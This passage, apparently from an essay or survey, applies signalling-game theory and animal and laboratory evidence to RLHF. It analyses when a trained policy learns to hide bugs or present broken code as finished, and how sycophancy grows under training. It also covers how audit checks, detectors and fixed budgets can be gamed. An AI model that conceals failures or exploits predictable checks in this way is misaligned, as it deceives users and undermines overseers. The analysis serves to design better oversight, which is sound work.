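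The penalty gap doesn't appear in the formula for the honest share. With G = 1, changing the gap has these effects:

| Penalty gap | Answers checked | Honest answers | Undetected deceptive answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 19% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 29% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 62% | 34% |

A harsher penalty deters the solver at first. But as deceptive answers become rarer, the auditor catches fewer of them and gains less from checking, so it checks less until deception is worthwhile again. Similarly, a higher cost of begging made parents more trusting and left the number of children who bluffed unchanged. With the solver and auditor, though, the harsher penalty increases the number of deceptive answers that get through.

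Poor detection reduces honesty much more. In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues allow for checks that miss some deceptive answers, and the auditor loses F whenever a check finds nothing wrong. If checks catch only half of the deceptive answers, the honest share in the example falls from 62% to 23%, even though the auditor checks twice as often. If they catch fewer than 38%, checking is never worthwhile, so the auditor stops and every answer is deceptive.

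Checks can also fail honest answers by mistake. Suppose they fail a tenth of honest answers, and the auditor gets R each time. Once R is above 4.7, the auditor profits from constant checking even if every answer is honest. If the penalty gap is large enough, the solver then stays honest, but the developer pays for endless checks that fail only honest answers.

Training may also not settle at the equilibrium. If all answers are honest and nobody checks, the solver gains by deceiving. The auditor then gains by checking, which makes honesty the better strategy again, and once the answers are honest, the auditor gains by stopping. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose adjusting both sets of rewards during training to keep the solver and auditor near the point where answers are honest and checks are rare. In one of their runs with fixed rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking code as the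 solver improved.

### Committing to a check rate

Suppose instead that the checker fixes a rate of 26% in advance and sticks to it. With a gain of 1 and a penalty gap of 4, a deceptive answer now loses on average, so the solver does best to be honest every time. When the checker was free to choose its rate, it checked 25% of answers, and 62% of all answers were honest. One more percentage point of checking raises that share to 100%, provided that the checker carries on when there is nothing left to find. This is hard to do because the checker loses 0.5 per check to effort and false alarms and never catches anyone, so anyone reviewing the budget would want to stop.

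Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification is the classic treatment of a checker who can commit to an auditing policy. In the model, a lender can pay to learn what a borrower has earned. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that auditing at random has advantages over always auditing certain reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this work to many senders and assumes that they settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the checker.

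The main application is public benefits. In one example, half of the applicants are of a low type, entitled to a payment of 1, and half are of a high type, entitled to 2. A low applicant who claims to be high receives 2 but pays a penalty of 4 if the agency audits the claim. At an audit rate of p, lying brings 2 − 4p and honesty brings 1, so low applicants do better by being honest once p exceeds 25%. The agency's own payoff is about 1.88 if it audits slightly more than 25% of the high claims. At exactly 25%, low applicants are indifferent, and if they all lie, the agency's payoff falls to 0.25. The agency therefore has no exact best rate, because at any rate above 25% it could do better by auditing slightly less. A real checker, who has to estimate G and L, would need to leave a margin.

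Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never make a committed checker worse off. If the penalty doubles, for example, the agency can halve its audit rate and spend less on audits without changing any applicant's incentives.

A fixed audit budget is more dangerous than a fixed audit rate. In the same example with 100 applicants, if all are honest, 50 claim to be high, and 13 audits cover just over a quarter of those claims. But if all 100 claim to be high, 13 audits cover only 13% of the claims, and everyone who lies can expect to gain. To rule this out, the agency needs capacity for more than 25 audits, about half of which it will never use. The same could happen to a developer who buys a fixed number of specialist hours. As more answers present broken programs as finished, each is less likely to be checked, and the expected reward for concealment rises.

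### Which case training resembles

Within a single training run, a developer can easily commit to a checking rate. If the code sends a random 26% of answers to specialists, it will keep doing so even after a thousand checks that find nothing wrong. The developer doesn't have to announce the rate, because the policy's rewards already reflect it. The main requirement is that the policy cannot predict which answers will go to a specialist. If specialists check only tasks with a certain format, training will favour honesty on those tasks and concealment on the others.

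People set the budget for checking between training runs. A team whose specialists found nothing wrong in the last run will be inclined to book fewer of them for the next, just as an auditor is tempted to check less after finding nothing wrong. Training the auditor alongside the solver creates the same problem during the run.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining a trained auditor with a commitment to random checks. A slower, more reliable judge reviews every answer the auditor flags as suspicious. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, at a rate the developer fixes in advance. If it finds a deceptive answer among them, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward, so the auditor can't gain simply by leaving answers unflagged.

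Suppose the auditor flags 40% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones, and random review covers 10% of the rest. The judge then sees 46% of the deceptive answers and 19% of the honest ones. If it fails 80% of the deceptive answers it sees and wrongly fails 5% of the honest ones, deceptive answers are about 36 percentage points more likely to be penalized than honest ones. If deception gains the solver 1 and the penalty gap is 4, a difference of 25 points is enough to deter it. Without the auditor's flags, the judge would have to review about 48% of all answers to achieve the same 36-point difference. The calculation assumes fixed flagging rates, but a solver in training may learn to write deceptive answers that the auditor doesn't flag.

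### Why receivers settle for unreliable signals

Dawkins and Guilford (1991) replied to Zahavi and Grafen in *The corruption of honest signalling* by examining the receiver's side of the problem, to which biologists had paid little attention. A red deer stag can learn a rival's strength from its roaring, but only by roaring back at full rate, which may exhaust them both. Female sage grouse prefer males that turn up regularly at the display ground, so they have to visit regularly themselves to identify those males. The features that make a signal hard to fake, such as its length, often also make it slow to assess.

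Dawkins and Guilford argue that receivers will therefore often accept a substitute that is easier to assess but less reliable. They call this a conventional signal, which places the sender in a category without guaranteeing the sender's quality. In many bird species, for example, a patch of plumage serves as a badge of status. Conventional signals work through the receiver's past experience with similar senders. A predator that has once tasted a foul yellow-and-black insect avoids others that look like it without tasting each one, so harmless insects with the same colours benefit too.

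Receivers keep cheats from taking over by occasionally probing, for instance by attacking a bird to see whether it is as strong as its badge suggests. Probing benefits receivers most when cheats are common, because when cheats are rare the attacker will probably end up fighting a bird that really is strong. Cheating therefore persists, and Dawkins and Guilford conclude that dishonest signals will be widespread.

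This is an inspection game described without equations. Probing is the check, and a fight with an honest, strong bird is F, the cost of a false alarm. Dawkins and Guilford expect probing to keep cheats at low frequencies, but under the formula for the honest share, that depends on the costs. The dishonest share is (A + F)/(R + F), which is 38% in the earlier example and falls to about 7% if a check costs 0.02 and a false alarm 0.05. Raising the value of a catch also reduces it. This fits an observation they cite, that birds respect badges less when food lies in one place and is worth fighting over.

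A reward model resembles a predator that judges insects by their warning colors. It has learned from answers that raters assessed, and it scores new answers by their similarity to those. If working programs in the comparisons usually came with tidy code and a confident summary, the policy can raise its score by copying these features without making the program work. In nature, predators keep false signals rare by sometimes tasting the insects. A reward model doesn't test the programs it scores, so training lacks this safeguard unless the developer adds checks of the programs themselves.

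### Which claims to check

Checks are useful only on claims that somebody would want to fake. In the benefits example, auditing the low claims wastes money because no high applicant gains by making one. Likewise, a developer with few specialist hours should spend them checking answers that present a program as finished rather than those that report a failure.

Senders can respond to checking by making claims that are hard to verify. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) studies a receiver who can pay to inspect a claim. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders with the best news make precise, truthful claims, and senders with the worst news copy them. The receiver inspects precise claims at random and never inspects vague ones.

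In the Verifiability Approach, a method of lie detection, investigators ask for details because liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. *Lie detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) models this approach with an investigator who pays to verify a statement, and verification is more reliable when the statement is more detailed. Details therefore raise the detection rate without more checks. "I ran it on 31 December 1969 and it returned an error" takes seconds to confirm, while "I tested it thoroughly" is hard to disprove. But a developer who penalizes false details and gives full marks to vague assurances will teach the policy to be vague.

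### Catching lies without punishing them

In some models a caught lie carries no penalty, and detection only tells the receiver that the claim was false. Whether detection alone is enough to keep the sender honest depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) assumes that they partly agree, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Full honesty can then be stable even if the receiver detects fewer than half of the lies, because a receiver who detects one can respond with an action the sender dislikes.

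Senders are no longer fully honest when they have no common interest with receivers. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the truth is, much as a policy is trained to get a high score. No equilibrium of the model is fully honest, and Min and Ederer point out that the same is true of a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which the two sides also have no common interest. More surprisingly, better detection leads the sender in Min and Ederer's model to lie more.

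Suppose 30% of a seller's products are good, and a buyer will buy any product with at least a 50% chance of being good. The seller always calls good products good, and commits in advance to lying about a share of the bad ones. If the buyer can't detect lies, the seller can lie about 43% of the bad products, or 30% of all products. Half of the products the seller praises are then good, which is just enough for the buyer to keep buying. If the buyer detects a quarter of the lies, praise that isn't detected as a lie becomes more convincing, so the seller can lie about 57% of the bad products. If the buyer detects half of the lies, the seller can lie about 86%. In all three cases the buyer ends up with the same number of bad products, and the detector leaves the buyer no better off.

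Once detection passes 57%, the seller is already lying about every bad product, and further improvements in detection do benefit the buyer. The seller then starts to describe some good products as bad, which makes the word "bad" ambiguous. A bad product that the seller truthfully calls bad never triggers the detector, and the buyer can now mistake it for one of the good ones.

The threshold formula explains why detection alone is such a weak deterrent here. A seller caught lying about a bad product loses a sale that honesty would have lost anyway, so L is zero and lying is profitable at any detection rate below 100%. The raters who gave every broken program 0.5 created the same incentive. The rest of the result applies less well to training, because Min and Ederer's seller plans how often to lie based on how the buyer will respond, whereas a policy in training follows the current reward and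 does not hold back to stay believable. With a fixed reward model and no penalty, training would push the policy to present every broken program as finished.

### Missed lies and false alarms

Any detector that produces a suspicion score needs a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more lies but raises more false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study this choice in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, using a game where the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong. They apply it to network security, where a defender disguises decoy machines as real ones and an attacker looks for signs of the disguise.

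When the two possible states are about equally likely and matter equally to the receiver, the detector's cut-off has a large effect on honesty. With a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of truthful messages, 75% of messages are true in equilibrium. If the cut-off is raised so that the detector catches 70% of lies and flags 10% of truthful messages, the gap between the two rates is still 60 points, but only 25% of messages are true. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that detectors set mainly to catch lies encourage honesty, while those set mainly to avoid false alarms encourage lying.

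The receiver guesses right 75% of the time in both cases, because a receiver who knows that most messages are false can believe the opposite. Numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues suggest that the receiver does best when the detector misses lies at the same rate as it flags truths. If both error rates are 20%, the receiver guesses right 80% of the time.

Their advice in favour of catching lies doesn't transfer easily to training. A policy wants a high score whether its program works or fails, so it has no reason to describe a working program as broken, and no rater would take "this is broken" as a sign that the program works. If the developer penalizes every flagged answer, false alarms fall on honest answers too, and the condition for deterrence becomes

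check rate × (detection rate − false-alarm rate) > G / (G + L).

Deterrence depends only on the difference between how often a detector flags lies and how often it flags honest answers, which is 60 percentage points for both detectors. With a threshold of 25%, either one deters deception if the developer applies it to more than 42% of the answers. At that rate of checking, the detector that catches 90% of lies penalizes about 12.5% of honest answers, while the other penalizes only about 4%. A developer who relies on penalties should therefore prefer the detector with fewer false alarms, the opposite of what Pawlick and colleagues recommend for encouraging honesty.

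### When the truth comes out later

A receiver who finds a report too hard to check may still learn the truth eventually. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this idea in 2006 to explain why news outlets slant their reports towards what their audience already believes. Readers don't know which outlets are good, so they reasonably take a report that fits their beliefs as a sign of quality. An outlet that wants a good reputation is then tempted to tell them what they expect to hear. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that outlets slant less when readers later receive independent evidence about what happened.

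In a simplified example, half of all news outlets are excellent and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 75% of the time. A reader thinks it 70% likely that a new law has worked. A reporter at an ordinary outlet finds evidence that it has failed. Combined with the initial 70% chance of success, this evidence makes failure 56% likely. If the outlet reports failure, the reader's confidence that the outlet is excellent falls from 50% to 43%. If it reports success, the reader's confidence rises to 54%. So if the truth never comes out, the outlet improves its reputation by reporting the opposite of what its evidence suggests.

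If the truth comes out, a correct report raises the reader's confidence to 57% and a wrong one lowers it to zero. The reader's confidence will then average 32% if the outlet reports failure and 25% if it reports success, so the outlet does better to report the failure it found. Honesty is the better choice overall only if the truth comes out in more than 61% of cases.

Prendergast's worker slanted reports for a similar reason, and the incentive would have disappeared only if the manager had checked the reports against the facts instead of his own impression. In RLHF, raters usually score an answer as soon as they have read it, before any user can discover, for example, that its code fails on dates before 1970.

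## Tests of the theory in simulations, animals and people

The conditions worked out so far show when honesty would last once it was common. They don't explain how honesty becomes common, and they assume that senders and receivers respond to costs and checks as the models require. Biologists and economists have tested both points using simulated populations, animals and people playing games for money.

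### Why stable honesty may never get started

In 2010 Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman simulated Maynard Smith's begging game with payoffs that make honest begging stable. They started populations of children and parents with random mixtures of strategies and used the replicator dynamics to model their evolution. As they recount in a later paper on method, honest begging evolved less often than outcomes in which begging carries no information. For some payoffs, fewer than 20% of the starting mixtures led to honest begging.

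The payoffs from the worked example show how this can happen. Food brings a needy child a net gain of 0.75 after subtracting its share of the parent's sacrifice. Suppose that healthy children never beg, half of the needy ones do at first, and some parents feed beggars while the rest feed nobody. If a child loses 0.3 by begging, begging benefits a needy child only when at least 40% of parents respond to it. Below that level, begging becomes rarer, but the share of responsive parents grows because every beggar is needy and feeding them leaves these parents better off than the others. Under the replicator dynamics, responsive parents reach 40% before begging dies out if they start at about 18% or more. If they start lower, begging dies out and being willing to respond to it no longer gives a parent any advantage.

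If begging has a cost of 0.6, honesty is still stable because the cost deters bluffers, but the cost also makes honesty harder to reach. Begging is worthwhile only when at least 80% of parents respond, and the share of responsive parents has to start at about 55% to reach that level in time.

Warnings about bugs could disappear in the same way. If raters mark them down at first, training may remove them before the developer teaches raters to reward them. The next batch of comparisons would then contain few warnings to reward.

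Communication can fail to start even when nobody gains by lying. In Lewis's game, the sender and receiver always get the same payoff. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, almost every starting population ends up communicating perfectly. With three of each, Huttegger and Zollman report that about 5% of populations end up with signals that only partly distinguish the states. Perfect communication is also far from guaranteed when there are two states and one is nine times as likely as the other. A receiver who ignores every signal and always acts as if the common state holds is already right 90% of the time, much like a rater who assumes that every program works.

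### A thousand random games

To test how general the problem is beyond a few chosen payoffs, Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 versions of the begging game at random. They gave each of the game's six parameters a value between 0 and 1, and kept only games in which parent and child disagree about feeding a healthy child and honest begging is stable. For each game they drew 1,000 starting populations, with four types of child (beg when needy, beg when healthy, always beg, never beg) and four matching types of parent in random proportions. They ran each population for 10,000 generations.

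In almost half of the games, honest begging evolved from only a tiny fraction of the starting populations. It did better where the penalty for begging was only slightly above the minimum that keeps healthy children quiet.

Kane and Zollman then drew another 1,000 games in which begging reduced fitness too little to sustain full honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed. They ran these for 50,000 generations because populations near a hybrid equilibrium change slowly. Partial honesty evolved considerably more often in this set than full honesty had in the first. It did poorly only when begging barely reduced fitness. Under the formula for the hybrid equilibrium, the share of beggars that parents feed approaches zero as the fitness lost by begging approaches zero, so the outcome becomes hard to distinguish from one where parents feed nobody.

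The two sets of games are not strictly comparable, because a hybrid equilibrium also requires that a parent who knows nothing would keep the food. Kane and Zollman therefore put two signals into the same game. One carried a large enough penalty for the child sending it to keep healthy children honest, and the other did not. In the worked example the dividing line is 0.25, so the two penalties might be 0.3 and 0.1. They again drew 1,000 games and ran each population for 50,000 generations.

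| Outcome in the game with two signals | How often it evolved |
|---|---|
| Full honesty, using the dear signal | Rarely, except where the dear signal cost barely more than the minimum |
| Partial honesty, using the cheap signal | More often than full honesty in the vast majority of games |
| No communication | Possible in every game, but much less common overall than partial honesty |

Full honesty was the more likely outcome only when the more costly signal was close to its minimum cost and the less costly one had almost no cost.

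These results are good evidence that we shouldn't expect honest begging wherever a cost would make it stable. They are weaker evidence about how common bluffing is in nature, because the payoffs and starting populations were drawn evenly between 0 and 1 rather than sampled from real species. The simulations also leave out mutation and random drift. Huttegger and Zollman found that adding mutation to a similar game made the hybrid equilibrium more important. When Kane and Zollman wrote, nobody had modelled drift, and little was known about hybrid equilibria in games where need varies continuously.

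For training, the biggest gap is that Kane and Zollman applied the same penalty to every beggar. They did not test penalties that fall only on liars, which a developer would want. In the worked example, if only false begging is penalized, needy children gain by begging as soon as a few parents respond, and the race never happens. A language model also doesn't start from a random mixture. Before any training on approval, it has learned from human text what "finished" and "this fails on dates before 1970" mean, and its raters have learned this too. The greater danger is therefore that training will erode honest communication, rather than that it will never start.

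### Populations that never settle

Populations circle around a hybrid equilibrium because each side responds to what the other is doing now, and overshoots. In the earlier example where begging costs 0.1, 64% of healthy children bluff at equilibrium and 40% of parents feed beggars. If more than 40% of parents feed beggars, healthy children do better by bluffing, so bluffing spreads. Once more than 64% of healthy children bluff, parents do better by refusing beggars, so fewer parents feed them. Bluffing keeps spreading until the share of parents who feed beggars drops below 40%, and then it declines. That share keeps falling until fewer than 64% of healthy children bluff.

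When only these strategies are present, the swings never die down, and the population keeps returning to where it started. Its average makeup over a full cycle equals the equilibrium, but a biologist who samples it once could find hardly any bluffers or almost only bluffers.

Real populations can behave like this. Maynard Smith knew of no realistic biological case without an evolutionarily stable strategy, but Huttegger and Zollman cite two found later. The mating tactics of male side-blotched lizards and the production of toxins by some bacteria both have the structure of rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one rival and loses to another. Neither is a case of signalling. Huttegger and Zollman also cite a 2011 result by Elliott Wagner for a signalling game in which sender and receiver never agree on the best action. Under the replicator dynamics, behaviour in this game is chaotic,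 and partial communication repeatedly emerges and collapses, although one would expect no communication.

A developer who repeatedly refits a reward model could see similar swings. If so, a low rate of concealment just after a refit would be poor evidence of the rate a few months later.

### Crabs with weak claws

Biologists testing whether costs keep signals honest often began by measuring how much energy animals use to signal. Several of the studies that Kane and Zollman cite found that signalling took little energy, including crowing by roosters and begging by nestlings, but another found that begging greatly increased the risk of predation. Penn and Számadó write that very few researchers have tried to test Grafen's actual model.

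Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show what keeps signals honest, because that depends on what an animal would lose by sending a false one. Biologists therefore need to observe animals that send false signals.

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses to fight rivals. If he loses it, he grows another. In the species *Uca annulipes*, the new claw looks as impressive as the original but is lighter and a weaker weapon. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that up to 44% of males had regrown claws, and that neither females nor rivals seemed able to tell these from originals by sight. Penn and Számadó cite this work among studies that contradict the assumption that signals are usually honest.

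A hybrid equilibrium could produce a rate of 44%, but the rate doesn't show that one exists. A crab doesn't choose to lose a claw, so the number of bluffers may depend mostly on how often claws come off and little on how often bluffing works. According to Kane and Zollman, Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Huttegger suggested in a 2013 paper that researchers look instead for variation among both senders and receivers, with some senders bluffing and some receivers refusing to believe them. They warned that without the right statistical tests, such a population may look like an honest one with some noise in the data.

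### Wasps with painted faces

Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* have black facial markings, which predicted body size and social dominance in the wasps that Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale studied. The pigment appears to take almost no resources to produce, so a weak wasp could presumably grow the markings of a strong one. In an experiment published in 2004, Tibbetts and Dale painted some wasps to change their markings and painted others without changing the pattern, then staged contests between pairs of unfamiliar wasps. Losers with altered markings received considerably more aggression from the winner than losers with unaltered ones.

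The painted controls rule out the paint itself as the cause, and pairing strangers at random rules out past conflict between the wasps. In 2010 Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo traced the punishment to a mismatch between a wasp's face and its behaviour. Lachmann and colleagues proposed this sort of penalty for human language, where signals take little effort to produce and receivers punish false ones. Penn and Számadó stress that honesty maintained by punishment is not an example of the handicap principle.

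The contests showed that a wasp with a false face suffers some loss (L is above zero), but not that its expected loss exceeds its gain, G. The face patterns may also work as a signal only in some populations. Jonathan Green and colleagues looked for benefits of the patterns in a large wild population in southern Spain and reported in 2013 that they had found no evidence of any. The earlier experiments used wasps in the United States, where the species is a recent arrival, so the populations may differ. Alternatively, the markings may matter less in the wild than in staged contests.

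### People who could lie but don't

Experimenters can control the payoffs in laboratory games, which they can't do in fieldwork. The economist Uri Gneezy published a well-known example in 2005. A sender knew how much each of two options would pay both players and told the receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who never saw the payoffs, then picked an option. Seventy-five pairs played each version of the game.

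| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

About 78% of receivers followed the advice, and most senders expected them to. A sender who cared only about money and expected to be believed would have lied every time. Concern for the other player explains some of the restraint, since people lied less when the lie did more harm. But when Gneezy let other people choose between the same payments directly, with no message, the selfish choice was much more common (66%, 42% and 90%), which suggests that many people also dislike lying itself.

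*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by a fixed bias. Three sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles, had 28, 32 and 32 subjects, mostly undergraduates, and no two subjects were paired more than once.

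| Sender's bias | Correlation of number and message, predicted | Observed | Receiver's average points, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium. As predicted, messages became less informative as the bias grew, and receivers relied on them less. But senders revealed more than predicted except at the smallest bias, and messages still carried some information at a bias of 4, where the theory predicts they would carry none. Playing 31 rounds made no clear difference.

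*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports an experiment in which subjects could write freely. They still exaggerated and still revealed more information than theory predicts, which suggests that these habits are not just a result of typing numbers into a computer.

Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) also tested partial honesty directly in the laboratory. In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, people played a game in which signalling cost something, but too little to align the players' interests. They learned to communicate anyway. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), concludes that partial communication can occur in these conditions. This suggests that something like the hybrid equilibrium can arise in practice, but finding some communication is a much weaker test than finding the predicted rates of bluffing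 and belief.

### Why a trained model may not share the restraint

How much of this applies to a policy depends on why people tell the truth. Gneezy's comparison suggests that people dislike lying, which works like the lying cost in Kartik's model. Cai and Wang instead explain their results by limited reasoning. Some of their senders reported the true number, and some receivers believed them. Slightly more strategic senders claimed the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and slightly more strategic receivers subtracted the bias. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this scheme. A model in which players understand each other but make random mistakes also fitted the data fairly well.

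Neither explanation gives much reason to expect restraint from a policy under strong optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning can find a profitable lie by trial and error, and it has far more than 31 rounds to do so. The sender in Skyrms and Barrett's simulation learned to give false alarms without any reasoning. A dislike of lying might survive more practice, but a policy has no such dislike unless its earlier training produced something equivalent. A model that learned from human text may start with a habit of telling the truth, and a KL penalty can help preserve it. If raters reward concealment, though, the reward works directly against that habit.

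The results on incentives are safer to apply to AI training, because a penalty that outweighs the gain from lying can deter even a sender without a conscience. In the Budapest experiment by Számadó and colleagues, people were honest when low-quality senders stood to lose more than they gained by lying, as theory predicts.

### Receivers who trust too much

The results of these experiments are not encouraging. They are better evidence about raters than about policies, because in RLHF the sender is a machine but the original judgements usually come from people.

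In Cai and Wang's game, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would average 71.6 points whatever the sender's bias. With a bias of 2 or less, receivers did better than that by listening. With a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8, so listening made them worse off. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages contained useful information, but receivers didn't discount them enough. When the message was 5, for instance, the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases. Taking that message literally would have earned about 70 points on average, and choosing 3 would have earned about 80.

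Letting people check part of a message doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied two-part messages in which the receiver could verify only one part. Receivers saw the sender's best evidence more often when the sender chose which part to reveal than when they chose for themselves, but they earned about the same either way. A coding assistant that picks which test to show its rater would be in the position of the sender who chooses.

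Silence is hard to interpret correctly. Suppose a sender has a number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. The sender can reveal the number or stay silent, but cannot lie. A sender with a 5 reveals it. Silence then implies a number from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so senders with a 3 or a 4 reveal theirs too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 also does better by revealing it. A receiver who follows this reasoning treats silence as a 1, and the sender gains nothing by hiding a low number.

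In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders left out. If a receiver in the example guesses 2.5 whenever the sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 both do better by staying silent.

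Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A rater who scores a program after five minutes and moves on to the next rarely gets feedback about bugs not mentioned in the answer. Developers could provide this feedback by showing raters which programs later failed, once they have scored a batch.

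## Mathematical results on training against human approval

Raters who are too trusting reward some misleading answers. How far training moves a policy towards those answers depends on how common they were at the start, how much more reward they receive than other answers, and how strongly training optimises for reward. In an idealised version of RLHF, a short formula combines these three factors.

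### The optimum as a reweighting

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Write the penalty as the KL divergence from the starting model divided by β. A larger β then means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure. If training can adjust every output's probability separately, the best policy gives an output y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on it. Whether the output is true doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so truth matters only as far as it affects the reward.

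Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are misleading. A misleading answer gets 1 more unit of reward than an honest one if nobody checks it, and 3 fewer if somebody does. Without checks, training at β = 4 multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by e⁴, or about 55. This raises the odds from 1:9 to about 6:1, so 86% of answers are misleading after training. If evaluators check a random 10% of answers, a misleading answer's average reward advantage falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and 55% of answers are misleading after training. If they check 30%, the advantage becomes −0.2 and the share of misleading answers falls to 5%.

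| Answers checked | Misleading share at β = 1 | At β = 4 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 55% | 98% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 8% | 5% | 1.5% |

The threshold G/(G + L) from the analysis of checking is the only row that never changes, because it doesn't depend on optimization pressure. The pressure determines how far the policy moves when the rate of checking is above or below the threshold. A developer who applies little pressure can therefore check much less often than the threshold requires and see only a modest rise in misleading answers.

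The link to evolution comes from asking how the optimum changes as β increases. Differentiating the formula gives

dπ(y)/dβ = π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

where r̄ is the policy's average reward at that β. This is the replicator equation, with β in place of time and with payoffs that stay fixed. It follows in one step from a lemma that Shapira and colleagues prove for traits in general, if the trait is simply "being output y". In the earlier example where silence about a bug scores 0.8 and a warning 0.5, silence took a little over seven units of time to spread from 10% of answers to half. Those are units of β.

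Because the payoffs stay fixed, there are no cycles and no hybrid equilibrium, unlike in the begging game. As β grows, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a related equation by following the training algorithm GRPO step by step. GRPO samples several answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the resulting equation, a behaviour with share p grows or shrinks in proportion to [p(1 − p)]², rather than p(1 − p) as in the replicator equation. Both equations predict the same direction of change, but a behaviour that makes up 1% of answers spreads about a hundred times more slowly than the replicator equation implies. A low rate of misleading answers early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the reward discourages them.

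### Traits that travel with reward

Developers usually care about a trait that many different outputs share, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact change in any such trait g between the starting model and the optimum:

change in average g = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of e^(βr). The second theorem covers weak optimization, where the change is approximately β × Cov₀(g, r). If the trait covaries positively with reward in the starting model, training increases it for small enough β.

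For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance with reward equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it, where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. If the starting model almost never agrees with false statements, p is close to zero for that trait, so weak training increases such agreement only slightly, even if the gap is large.

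Neither theorem requires the trait to cause the reward. If confident answers are more often correct, rewarding correctness will make the policy more confident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study this side effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait visible in the output, one training update changes the trait's average by Cov(ω, s), where s is an answer's score for the trait and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that was not part of the reward spread when it was positively correlated with the hidden quality that the reward measured, and declined when the correlation was negative.

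Price's equation holds for any update by any algorithm, including updates to a real network whose outputs share weights. Soubki and colleagues' estimates tracked sycophancy closely in a small language model. The equation accounts for drift exactly, but ω has to be measured after the update, so the equation, unlike the idealised formula, can't predict from the reward alone what a network will do.

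A reward model can also be used without any training, in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method, with a power of the answer's rank in place of e^(βr). Random checks work badly with this method. With the rewards from the worked example and 30% of answers checked, each draw has a 7% chance of being a misleading answer that escaped a check, and any such answer scores higher than every honest one. With 16 draws, the selected answer is misleading 69% of the time. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because answers that fail a check already score too low to be selected. In KL-regularised training, by contrast, the same rate of checking reduces misleading answers.

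### How raters create the gap

Sycophancy can grow when a reward model scores agreement higher than correction, and Shapira and colleagues trace this difference to raters' comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers. They measure the raters' bias as the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If the usual preference formula describes the raters exactly and the developer has unlimited data, this bias equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula fits only roughly, the bias must exceed a margin of error to guarantee that agreement earns the higher average reward.

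Training can make agreement rarer even when raters choose it most of the time. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where the user's claim is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very weak training makes agreement slightly rarer.

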